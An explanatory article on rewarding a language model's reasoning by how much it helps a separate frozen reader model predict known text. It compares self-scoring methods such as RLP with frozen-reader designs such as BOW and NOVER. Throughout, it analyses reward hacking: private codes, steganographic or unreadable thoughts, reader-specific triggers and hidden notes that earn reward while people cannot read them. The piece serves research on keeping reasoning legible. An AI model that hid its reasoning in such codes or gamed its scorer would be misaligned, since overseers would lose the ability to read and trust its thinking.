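# Scoring a language model's thoughts with a separate frozen reader model

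## Rewarding a thought for helping a second model predict

Language models often answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate reasoning. Developers can train that reasoning directly. They take a text whose continuation they know, let the model write some reasoning partway through, and check whether the reasoning makes the real continuation easier to predict. If it does, training makes similar reasoning more frequent. In the best-known systems, the model that writes the reasoning also predicts the continuation. Alternatively, a second model can make the prediction, with its weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour) fixed throughout training.

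The *policy* is the model in training, and a *thought* is the reasoning text it writes. The *target* is the real next word, answer or passage whose probability is used to score the thought. The *reader* is whichever model receives the thought and assigns that probability. A *frozen reader*'s weights never change while the policy trains.

### How a language model gives text a probability

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To generate text, the model samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

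The same machinery can score text that somebody else wrote. One feeds in the real passage, notes the probability the model gave each real token in light of everything before it, and multiplies these numbers together. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so in practice one adds logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the preceding text, $y$ is the passage and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. Scoring a known passage is much faster than generating one, because the network can process the whole passage in one pass instead of token by token. A thought is added to $x$ as extra text, and a good one raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next.

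### How reward changes what the policy writes

Nobody has a list of correct thoughts for the policy to imitate, so developers use reinforcement learning. The policy samples a thought, a scoring rule turns it into a number (the reward), and training adjusts the weights so that high-reward thoughts become more probable. Policy-gradient methods make the adjustment along this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

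Here $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ writes the thought $z$ after the prompt $x$, and $J$ is the expected reward. The gradient on the right is the change in weights that would make $z$ more probable. The advantage $A(z)$ measures how much better $z$ scored than a baseline. Training makes $z$ more probable when $A(z)$ is positive and less probable when it is negative.

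An older method, PPO, compares rewards against a baseline from an extra network, which learns to estimate rewards and is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt (64 per question in the DeepSeekMath run), and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

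*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a training method of the same name, gives an example in which four thoughts for one prompt earn rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The mean is −0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so GRPO would assign advantages of roughly −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Training therefore makes the last thought more likely, even though all four made prediction worse. This still raises the expected reward, because probability moves from worse thoughts to less bad ones. The paper's version scales the differences from the mean by a constant instead of the standard deviation, and one update raises the expected reward from −0.550 to −0.528.

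### Likelihood gain

The reward at issue here is the *likelihood gain*, the log-probability of the target with the thought minus its log-probability without it:

$$r(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the reader assigns the target a probability of 0.05 given the prompt alone and 0.60 given the prompt and the thought. The gain is $\ln(0.60/0.05) = \ln 12$, or about 2.48 nats. A thought that lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.05 would have a gain of −2.48 nats.

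The gain depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.012 also gives a gain of ln 12, although the target remains very unlikely. Because no probability can exceed 1, the maximum gain shrinks as the starting probability rises. It is ln 20, about 3.0 nats, from a start of 0.05, and about 0.1 nats from a start of 0.90.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the gain, averaged over the continuations that could really follow, equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the standard measure of a language model's prediction error. It can be computed from a text with a known continuation, without a human grader or a program that checks answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward sources, classifies rewards of this general kind as "reference-anchored", meaning that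 they measure how well reasoning supports or reconstructs an available target.

The no-thought term is the same for every thought written for a given prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Experimenters can use it to see whether thinking helped at all, but it doesn't affect which thoughts in the group score highest.

### Self-scoring, from Quiet-STaR to RLP

In *self-scoring*, the policy's own current weights serve as the reader. Training thoughts this way on ordinary text goes back to *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024). Its model wrote a short thought after every token of a web page, and a small extra network set the weights for mixing the predictions made with and without the thought. A thought's reward was the log-likelihood of the next few real tokens minus the average across thoughts sampled at the same position. An ordinary prediction loss also trained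 the model's predictions directly.

The team trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on mathematical web text. Without training on the test tasks, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Most tokens in the text hardly benefited. The improvement was mainly on tokens that were hard to predict, as expected from the ceiling on the gain. A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), trains a model in stages to eventually predict without thought tokens.

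RLP is a cleaner example, because it drops the blending network and the separate prediction loss. It works like this:

1. The method picks one random position in a document. The policy reads the text up to that point and writes 16 thoughts about what comes next.
2. The same network, with the same weights, reads the text plus each thought and assigns a probability to the real next token.
3. A slowly averaged copy of the network assigns a probability to that token without any thought. After each training step, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the policy's.
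4. The reward is the difference of the two log-probabilities, and a group comparison much like GRPO's turns the 16 rewards into advantages.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the averaged copy's lag discourages reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It is hard to see how it could under their own formula. The copy never receives a thought, so it cannot penalize a strange one, and its term is identical for all 16 thoughts and cancels out of the advantages. They tried four averaging rates and found overall scores between 38.8 and 39.5, a spread that could easily be noise.

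RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while further ordinary pretraining on the same number of input tokens raised it only to 30.9. After identical later training for all three models, the RLP model averaged 42.5, compared with 39.3 for the original and 39.9 for the one with extra pretraining. On the larger Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, RLP raised the average from 42.8 to 61.3, but its lead was smaller after later training, when it scored 68.1 against 65.3 for the original. RLP lowered the 12B model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, from 70.6 to 57.2, though the RLP model scored higher than the original after later training.

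RLP treats each reward as a constant and sends no gradient through it. This can give the impression that the reader stands still. To see why it doesn't, write out the full gradient of the expected log-likelihood when one set of weights does both jobs:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

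The first term trains the writer by making helpful thoughts more frequent. The second trains the reader to predict better from whatever thought it receives. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares such rewards on question answering, likens the second term to supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer. RLP keeps only the first term. But that term still changes $\theta$, and the same weights will read the next batch of thoughts, so every update to the writer also changes the reader. This coupling is looser than in Quiet-STaR, where a loss trains the predictions directly.

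Self-scoring is also still used for question answering. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the policy's answer with the true answer and uses the current policy's log-likelihood of the true answer as the reward.

### Private codes and the case for a second model

Because the writer and reader change together, they could settle on a *private code*, in which words take on meanings from the joint training that outsiders cannot read. Suppose the policy happens to open its thoughts with "Notably" a little more often when a number seems likely to come next. If the shared weights also come to favour numbers after "Notably", both habits earn reward and further training can strengthen them together, although a human reader would have no reason to expect a number after that word. Hatamizadeh and colleagues answer a related objection, that self-scoring might only inflate the model's confidence. They reply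 that the reward depends on the real next token, so confidence in a wrong token loses reward. That seems right, but a private code would still earn reward because it leads to correct predictions. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in Quiet-STaR explicitly keeps thoughts interpretable, and they expect partial readability only because the network learned from human language. The direct evidence on RLP is a manual check of 50 thoughts, which its developers found grammatical and relevant. This counts against outright gibberish, but it can't show that the words help the network for the reasons a human would assume. The developers report no test in which a different model reads the thoughts. None of this work demonstrates a private code either, so the worry is theoretical for now.

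The proposal is to use a second model with fixed weights $\phi$ as the reader. It receives the prompt $x$ and the thought $z$, and the reward becomes $\log p_\phi(y \mid x, z) - \log p_\phi(y \mid x)$. The reader's probabilities no longer depend on the policy's weights, so the second term of the gradient above vanishes, along with its side effect on the reader. Only the policy can adapt, and it has to write thoughts that make the fixed reader assign $y$ a higher probability.

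Other work has used separate readers of this kind, mostly for different reasons. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, use a frozen off-the-shelf model because they want to keep thoughts from favouring a single next word. VR-CLI, a reward for training models to plan the next chapter of a story, also takes its probabilities from a fixed model. Its designers wanted a training signal for a task with no checkable right answer.

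The closest match to RLP with a frozen reader is a simplified version that Shen and colleagues trained as a baseline for their own method. The ten benchmark scores they report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct average 69.7 before this training and 69.6 after it. These scores don't show that the frozen reader prevented a gain, because the model was already instruction-tuned, the training text was narrative prose, and there was no self-scoring run under the same conditions for comparison.

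## What freezing the reader rules out and what it leaves open

The main argument for a frozen reader concerns a symmetry in joint training. Suppose training can change both the writer and the reader. Take any invertible relabelling $\sigma$, a rule that exchanges thoughts for other thoughts so that no two end up the same. Build a new writer that produces $\sigma(z)$ exactly as often as the old one produced $z$, and a new reader that responds to $\sigma(z)$ exactly as the old one responded to $z$:

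$$\pi'(\sigma(z) \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x), \qquad p'(y \mid x, \sigma(z)) = p(y \mid x, z)$$

The new pair then earns the same expected reward as the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi'}\big[\log p'(y \mid x, z')\big]$$

The no-thought term doesn't change.

For example, let $\sigma$ swap "even" and "odd" inside thoughts. The writer outputs "odd" when a total is even, the reader decodes "odd" as even, and the predictions are as good as before. Ten interchangeable words allow 3,628,800 relabellings, including the one that leaves English unchanged, and all of them get the same score.

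*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses the same fact about cooperative games, that relabelling both partners' strategies consistently leaves their joint score unchanged. In its example, two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and both win a point if they choose the same one. Partners who trained together can agree on a lever and win every time, but strangers who pick at random match one time in ten. Hu and colleagues then lowered the reward for one lever to 0.9 points. Jointly trained pairs still chose levers worth a full point, scoring perfectly with each other but failing with partners from other training runs. Agents trained with randomly relabelled versions of their partners settled on the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers could single out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes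 the same problem for robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. English resembles the 0.9 lever in that outsiders can find it but a jointly trained pair gets no extra reward for choosing it.

The argument is about what writers and readers could do in principle, but real networks are less flexible. Under self-scoring, a single network has to write the code, read it and still read "odd" as odd in ordinary documents. Many relabellings would be too complicated to learn. But these obstacles come from the network and its training history. The likelihood reward doesn't keep the thoughts in English, so that depends on the starting weights, any penalties for departing from them, and an optimiser that moves in small steps.

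### How much depends on the starting point

The design in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows this dependence in language models. One model describes a vector of another model's internal activity in words, a second model turns the description back into a vector, and both learn from how close the result is to the original. The team points out that nothing in this objective requires readable text. They first train both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and add a KL penalty, which discourages the first model's output probabilities from drifting. With these measures, the descriptions stay readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. The team hasn't seen a hidden code emerge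 with both measures in place, but thinks one probably would with enough optimisation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests the same design on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. One version started from deliberately false descriptions and another from honest ones. After reinforcement learning, the first recovered 68% of the variance in the vectors and the second recovered 70%. Yet a Claude model rated 99.3% of the first version's claims implausible. Even in the honest version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

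The false starting descriptions almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and a version trained only on the paragraph about that word recovered 67% of the variance. Much of the false text may therefore be filler, so this result doesn't clearly demonstrate a code. Or the errors may follow a pattern that the second model learned to interpret. Either way, the reconstruction score barely separates mostly false descriptions from more plausible ones.

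Fluent sentences can also take on private meanings. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. A pair that invented its own language succeeded in 98% of difficult cases, while human listeners got 50%, the rate of chance. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so its messages were always grammatical. When the reward trained only how the speaker chose captions, the co-trained listener scored 88% and humans 92%. When it also trained both agents' vision networks, the listener rose to 96% and humans fell to 88%. In one test, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which fitted both pictures, so humans could only guess, but the listener picked the right one.

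### What changes when only the writer can adapt

With frozen weights $\phi$, nobody can build the relabelled reader. The writer can still replace $z$ with $\sigma(z)$, but its reward stays the same only if

$$\log p_\phi(y \mid x, \sigma(z)) = \log p_\phi(y \mid x, z)$$

The reader must already respond to both thoughts in the same way. A writer that uses "odd" to mean "even" misleads a frozen reader and loses reward. Freezing therefore rules out codes whose meaning the reader would have to learn during training. The reader can still follow a notation defined in the thought itself, such as Q for the number of apples, but then anyone else can read the definition too.

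Lazaridou and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. They trained four types of speaker, once with a listener that learned alongside them and once with a listener that had learned from informative human captions and then stayed fixed. With the co-trained listener, three of the speakers did better with their own listener than with humans, by 10, 23 and 11 percentage points. With the fixed listener, those gaps shrank to 6, 12 and 7 points, and human accuracy rose by between 1 and 6 points for three of the four speakers and fell by 3 for the other. The fourth type of speaker did about equally well with listeners and humans in both cases. With roughly 400 human judgements per speaker, changes in human accuracy this small could be noise. The pattern supports the symmetry argument, but the remaining gaps suggest that speakers also learned to suit the fixed listener in ways that didn't help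 people.

This is expected, because a frozen reader ranks thoughts only by their effect on its own predictions. English scores well to the extent that the reader's earlier training taught it to use English, and anything else that affects its predictions is scored the same way. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the related point that removing arbitrary conventions between cooperating agents doesn't by itself determine what they should coordinate on.

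### Triggers for one reader and text that works on many

A reader-specific trigger earns more reward than reasoning whenever it raises the target's probability more. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case. In its games, a speaker describes one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a frozen listener. The first listener had learned from captions with a vocabulary of 15 tokens. A speaker restricted to those tokens reached 90% accuracy on new games with this listener and 80% with listeners it had not trained with. Another speaker could use all of the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained with a frozen listener that accepted them. This speaker reached 94% on new games with that listener but 36% with unfamiliar ones, where chance is 33%. Only 1% of its tokens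 came from the ordinary vocabulary of shapes and colours.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the listener's overconfidence. It gave firm answers to strings unlike any it was trained on, and the speaker found strings that produced the right answers. A large language model would probably be harder to exploit, because it has seen nearly all of its tokens in context. The speaker also learned only from the listener's choices, whereas a policy normally starts out writing English. The experiment shows that a frozen reader can reward nonsense, but it gives little evidence of how often a language model would do so.

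Using several readers helps against triggers. A speaker trained on the averaged predictions of 30 separately trained listeners did about as well with unfamiliar listeners as with the original ones. However, only 48% of its tokens came from the ordinary vocabulary. Some of the others may have been harmless padding, but the speaker clearly didn't need ordinary language to succeed with new listeners.

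An invented example with two readers, A and B, shows why. The numbers are likelihood gains in nats.

| Thought | Gain under A | Gain under B | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain steps | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.8 |
| Trigger specific to A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| Unreadable text that works on both | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.35 | 2.1 |

Training on A alone selects the trigger. Averaging the two readers' scores removes the trigger's advantage, and taking the minimum penalizes it more, but both rules then select the unreadable text instead of the plain steps.

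In a GRPO group with one thought of each kind, the plain steps would have a negative advantage under A alone and a slightly negative one under the mean. Under the minimum, their advantage would be positive at first, because the trigger lowers the group average to 1.33. Once training had made the trigger rare, the plain steps would mostly be compared with the unreadable text, which scores higher. For the plain steps to score higher, another part of the reward, such as a penalty on improbable text, would have to lower the unreadable text's score by more than 0.45 nats under the mean or 0.3 under the minimum.

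Adding readers helps only if at least one of them responds poorly to the unreadable text. Readers with similar training may share the same odd responses, which is also a concern with automatically optimised prompts. The reward favours such text for the same reason it favours a trigger. Testing on a held-out reader may not detect such text.

### Notations, stated answers and private notes

A policy could also write its thoughts in a notation that the reader learned before training began, such as French, algebra, clipped shorthand or Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits. If the reader follows the notation as well as English, the reward doesn't penalise it. If thought length is limited, training can favour a compact notation because it fits more steps into the same space. These notations are less troubling than a private code because people can translate them, but the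 reward doesn't measure how many people can read a thought.

Stating the answer is a more direct way to raise the reward, and it earns clearly more when the answer is correct. In the earlier example, a thought that raised the target's probability from 0.05 to 0.60 gained 2.48 nats. Writing the correct answer outright might raise it to 0.99 and gain 2.99. The policy isn't given the target, so it still has to work out or guess the answer. If a wrong answer lowered the target's probability to 0.001, the policy would lose 3.91 nats, and stating a guess would score better on average than writing nothing only if the guess were right at least 57% of the time. The reward therefore encourages accurate answers, but it gives the policy no incentive to show its steps if it can reach the answer without writing them down.

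Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered a similar shortcut, in which the describing model copies the text that produced the vector. They saw occasional verbatim quotation but not wholesale copying. Their descriptions were under 500 tokens and many of the texts were longer, so copying those in full was impossible. A length limit offers much less protection for thoughts, because a short answer to a question fits easily into one.

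Some content may matter to the policy without changing the reader's prediction. A thought might contain a part $u$ that doesn't affect the prediction, followed by a part $v$ that does. Because the policy conditions on $u$ when it generates $v$, it can change the labels in $u$ and its interpretation of them together without changing the distribution of $v$ or the reward. The policy is both writer and reader of $u$, so this is the same symmetry as in joint training. For example, the policy might count with private marks in $u$ and then write "the total is 4" in $v$.

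The reward neither penalises nor encourages useless content of this kind. But if the private marks help the policy find the right total, the reward favours them indirectly, because thoughts that contain them are more likely to reach it. The policy could also use such marks after training, when it answers questions itself, and later training that rewards its own answers would encourage this. Real readers seldom ignore text completely, so strange marks might disturb their predictions enough to lower the reward, but freezing the reader doesn't guarantee that.

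A tight length limit removes useless additions quickly, at least in one related case. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description. The sentence disappeared within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. When praise of Carthage was worked into the descriptions instead, mentions fell to 9% after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. The paper attributes the first result to a limit of 150 tokens, because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping to reconstruct anything. Private notes that help the policy would justify the tokens they use, so the same limit might not remove them.

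### Readers that follow the policy at a distance

Some designs fall between a frozen reader and self-scoring. A developer can periodically replace the reader with a copy of the policy, or gradually move the reader's weights towards the policy's. With periodic replacement, the reader is frozen between replacements, but each new copy reads text in whatever way the policy has learned to, so a private code can develop over several rounds.

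*NOVER* (2025), a method for training reasoning on questions with known answers, combines both ideas. Its reader starts as a copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, the reader's weights become 90% of their old value plus 10% of the policy's. After 1,000 steps, the starting weights still make up about 35% of the reader, and after 5,000 steps, the longest run in the main experiments, about 0.5%. Training updates the policy on both its thoughts and the answers it writes after them, so the weights later mixed into the reader have had some training in using the policy's thoughts.

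RLP's slowly averaged copy of the policy moves at almost the same pace as NOVER's reader. After 100 steps, its old weights still make up about 90% of the average. The copy never reads a thought, but if it were used as a reader, it would follow the policy about as closely. These percentages describe weights, and changing the weights by half needn't change the reader's interpretation by half. But the room for the policy and reader to develop a shared code depends on how far the reader moves over the whole run, and a lag mainly delays that movement.

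NOVER argues that a frozen reader falls out of step with an improving policy, so it updates the reader during training. In its experiments without these updates, some runs produced long, garbled thoughts, while in others the thoughts shrank to little more than a keyword naming the subject of the question. Updating the reader reduced both problems, although thoughts still occasionally grew very long. Training became stable once short, effective thoughts also earned a reward and badly formatted outputs earned none.

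This is the most relevant evidence against a frozen reader, but NOVER's scoring formula complicates it. The method scores a thought by the perplexity of the true answer, which measures the reader's surprise, so lower is better. Before taking the exponential, it divides the average surprise per token by $1 + \log |z|$, where $|z|$ is the thought's length in tokens. With an average surprise of 1 nat, a thought of 100 tokens gets a perplexity of about 1.20 and one of 1,000 tokens gets 1.13, even if the extra 900 tokens change nothing. Training would therefore favour long thoughts with any reader. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because updating the reader helped under the same formula, and it doesn't explain the shrinking thoughts. The experiments also don't test whether outsiders can follow the thoughts from the stable runs. A reader that adapts to the policy could make training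 more stable at the expense of readability.

### What training is likely to find

A reward can permit a code that training never discovers. Reinforcement learning reinforces only thoughts the policy samples, and a policy that starts from a pretrained language model mostly samples ordinary text. For example, a run that scores 16 thoughts for each of 1,000 prompts at each of 1,000 steps scores 16 million thoughts in all. If the policy initially writes a particular trigger once in a billion thoughts, the run has about a 1.6% chance of sampling it.

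This estimate is reassuring only for triggers that work only when they appear whole. If a single odd word already adds a little reward, the policy will write it more often, and thoughts with a second odd word then become easier to find. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that training pressure on reasoning text can lead models to replace their usual wording. Such substitutions can build up gradually when each one raises the reward. With a frozen reader, each substitution has to work on the reader as it already is, whereas a reader that is also being trained can learn to accept it. NOVER's garbled outputs also came from models that began with ordinary language, so starting that way doesn't always keep thoughts readable.

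How hard a code is to learn also depends on what it has to convey. A single word can signal a conclusion, but in a hidden calculation the model has to be able to use each step in the next. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models learn to pass hidden messages far more easily than they learn to reason in a hidden form. Training therefore seems more likely to produce stated answers, and short cues that point the reader towards the right prediction, than long disguised calculations. Stated answers are probably the easiest for training to find, since language models already tend to end their reasoning with one.

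## Deciding what the reader is shown

A reader can receive the original context together with the thought, or the thought alone. RLP gives the predicting model both, so its reward depends on $p(y \mid x, z)$. BOW withholds the context and uses $p(y \mid z)$. This choice affects what the policy has to write. For a reader that has the story, "then she must have taken the other key" can be a useful thought. Without the story, the thought also has to explain who she is and which door the keys open.

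### What a thought can add to its own context

The policy writes a thought from the context and some random sampling, without seeing the target. For anyone who already has the context, the thought therefore carries no further information about the target in Shannon's sense:

$$I(Y; Z \mid X) = 0, \qquad p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x)$$

The quantity on the left is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the thought would reduce uncertainty about the target for an observer with the context and unlimited time to compute. A perfect reader would already know the true probability of every continuation, so every thought would have a likelihood gain of zero. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the same result to algebra teaching. Reasoning that a model generates from a pupil's answer to one question adds no information about the pupil's misconception, but a second answer from the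 pupil could.

Hiding the context gives a perfect reader something to reward, but it isn't reasoning. Such a reader predicts best from a thought that keeps everything in the context that bears on the target, and a word-for-word copy does that perfectly. Reasoning earns reward only because real readers can't work out everything that follows from the text in front of them. (They may also lack facts that the policy knows, which a thought can supply.)

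Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with one who must choose from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

This is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set achieves when it receives $X$. Usable information is how much receiving $X$ lowers that surprise, compared with receiving nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary Shannon information. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information. In their example, someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an encrypted message, so it holds the same Shannon information as the plain text, but an ordinary language model can predict almost nothing from it until someone else decrypts it.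 *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the rule that processing cannot add Shannon information, because decryption only makes the existing information easier to use.

A reader that has the context needs the conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the usable information in one variable beyond another:

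$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

This can be positive even though the Shannon quantity is zero. The question "What is 47 × 86?" fully determines the answer, 4,042, but a reader that must answer immediately may give it little probability. If the reader also sees a thought containing the two partial products, 3,760 and 282, it only has to add them.

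The likelihood gain is close to the single-example version of usable information, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes can be negative. Average usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require $\mathcal{V}$ to include predictors that ignore their input, and they pick the best predictor separately with and without that input. A frozen reader is a single predictor that isn't refitted to ignore a distracting thought, so its average gain can be negative.

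A transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a longer text gives it more to process in parallel but no more steps in sequence. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, it has to write tokens and read them back to compute for longer. A reader that scores a target in one pass doesn't do this. The team trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of symmetry operations. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the team erased this working. Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems when they had to answer without their reasoning.

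So a reader that has the whole question can still need the thought. He and colleagues also prove that some computation of fixed depth can recover the answer from the finished reasoning at least as accurately as the model does. A given frozen reader may not perform that computation, and the proof doesn't require the reasoning to be readable by people. Some of the loss on the mathematics problems probably comes from removing a stated answer, because when the team kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already gave the answer.

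### How BOW scores a thought by itself

In BOW, Shen and colleagues hide the context from the reader model so that it can't predict the next word from the passage without using the thought. They want thoughts that describe the range of plausible words, and they worry that rewarding support for the observed word teaches a model to argue that no other word is possible. In one of their examples, a passage describes Mary, who works in a hospital among patients and medical staff, and stops just before naming her job. The next word is "nurse", but "doctor" would also fit.

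The policy is either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reads a passage and writes five thoughts about the next word. A frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives each thought separately, with an instruction to predict the next word of a context it doesn't have. In the basic version, BOW-Core, the reward is simply the probability of the first token of the real next word:

$$r_{\text{core}}(z) = p_\phi(y \mid z)$$

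Before computing the reward, BOW flattens the reader's distribution with a temperature of 5, which divides every difference in log-probability by five. A token that was 32 times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely. If the real token isn't among the reader's 100 most likely tokens, the reward is zero.

BOW-Reg, the full method, adds a breadth term:

$$r_{\text{reg}}(z) = p_\phi(y \mid z) - 0.1\,\big\lVert p_\phi(\cdot \mid z) - p_\phi(\cdot \mid x) \big\rVert_1$$

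The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction from the thought and the prediction from the context. This sum can't exceed 2, so the term subtracts at most 0.2. The reader does receive the context here, but in a separate pass used only for comparison.

Shen and colleagues trained on about 45,000 positions in narrative prose, which another language model had selected because predicting the next word took some reasoning. They made one pass through the data, so each policy sampled roughly 225,000 thoughts. They also turned off GRPO's usual KL penalty, so no explicit term kept the policy near its starting distribution.

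### What the two theorems assume

The paper's Theorem 1 is an argument for scoring the thought alone. It uses the logarithm of BOW-Core's reward and assumes that the reader is approximately calibrated, so that $p_\phi(y \mid z)$ matches how often $y$ really follows when the policy writes $z$. Under these assumptions, maximizing the expected reward approximately minimizes $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty that remains about the target after reading the thought. Because the policy writes the thought without seeing the target, the following identity also holds:

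$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The left side is the predictive information in the context that is missing from the thought. It is zero when the thought predicts the target as well as the context does.

Calibration is a strong assumption for a frozen reader, because how often $y$ follows $z$ depends on how the policy uses words, and training changes that while the reader stays fixed. Like the reward in joint training, mutual information stays the same under any invertible relabelling, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the thoughts to be in English. A thought that copied out the context would also reduce the gap to zero.

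Replacing the reward with its logarithm also changes which thoughts score best. Suppose the next word is "nurse" 60% of the time, "doctor" 30% and "therapist" 10%. Under BOW-Core, a thought that leads the reader to exactly these probabilities scores $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$ on average, while one that makes the reader certain of "nurse" scores 0.60. If the reader's prediction from the context is accurate, the breadth term lowers the second thought's score by 0.08, but at 0.52 it is still higher. The high temperature prevents such certainty, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but the reward still favors making the reader overconfident. Under a logarithmic reward, the accurate thought would score higher.

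This may help explain why some of BOW-Core's thoughts drifted during training towards listing only a few candidate words or stating the favourite in slightly longer prose. Shen and colleagues saw this drift and introduced the breadth term to discourage it.

Theorem 2 is the argument against showing the reader the context. It assumes that a reader with both the context and the thought predicts perfectly. As shown above, every thought then earns the same reward, and the expected training signal for the thoughts is zero. The theorem is correct, but no real reader predicts perfectly. A real reader that predicts almost as well without the thought creates a different problem. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny differences in reward become full-sized advantages, and training could amplify noise.

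### What BOW's experiments show

Shen and colleagues compared BOW with two other reinforcement learning methods. In their binary-reward baseline, modelled on *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the policy reasons, names one next word and receives a reward of 1 if the word's first token is correct and 0 otherwise. IGR, the simplified version of RLP mentioned earlier, rewards the likelihood gain under a frozen copy of the initial policy, which also receives the context.

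The table gives each method's average on ten multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge, then its results on two tests of ambiguity. SharedRef measures how often a model correctly handles an ambiguous reference. The last columns show how often a model defines a word with several meanings as if it had only one, so lower is better. All numbers are percentages.

| Method | Ten tests, Qwen | Ten tests, Llama | SharedRef, Qwen | SharedRef, Llama | Single meaning, Qwen | Single meaning, Llama |
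|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 69.7 | 67.1 | 36.1 | 14.1 | 48.2 | 28.2 |
| Binary reward | 66.4 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 13.7 | 48.5 | 25.0 |
| IGR | 69.6 | 66.9 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 61.1 | 28.2 |
| BOW-Core | 69.7 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 21.2 | 44.4 | 8.6 |
| BOW-Reg | 70.8 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 7.4 |

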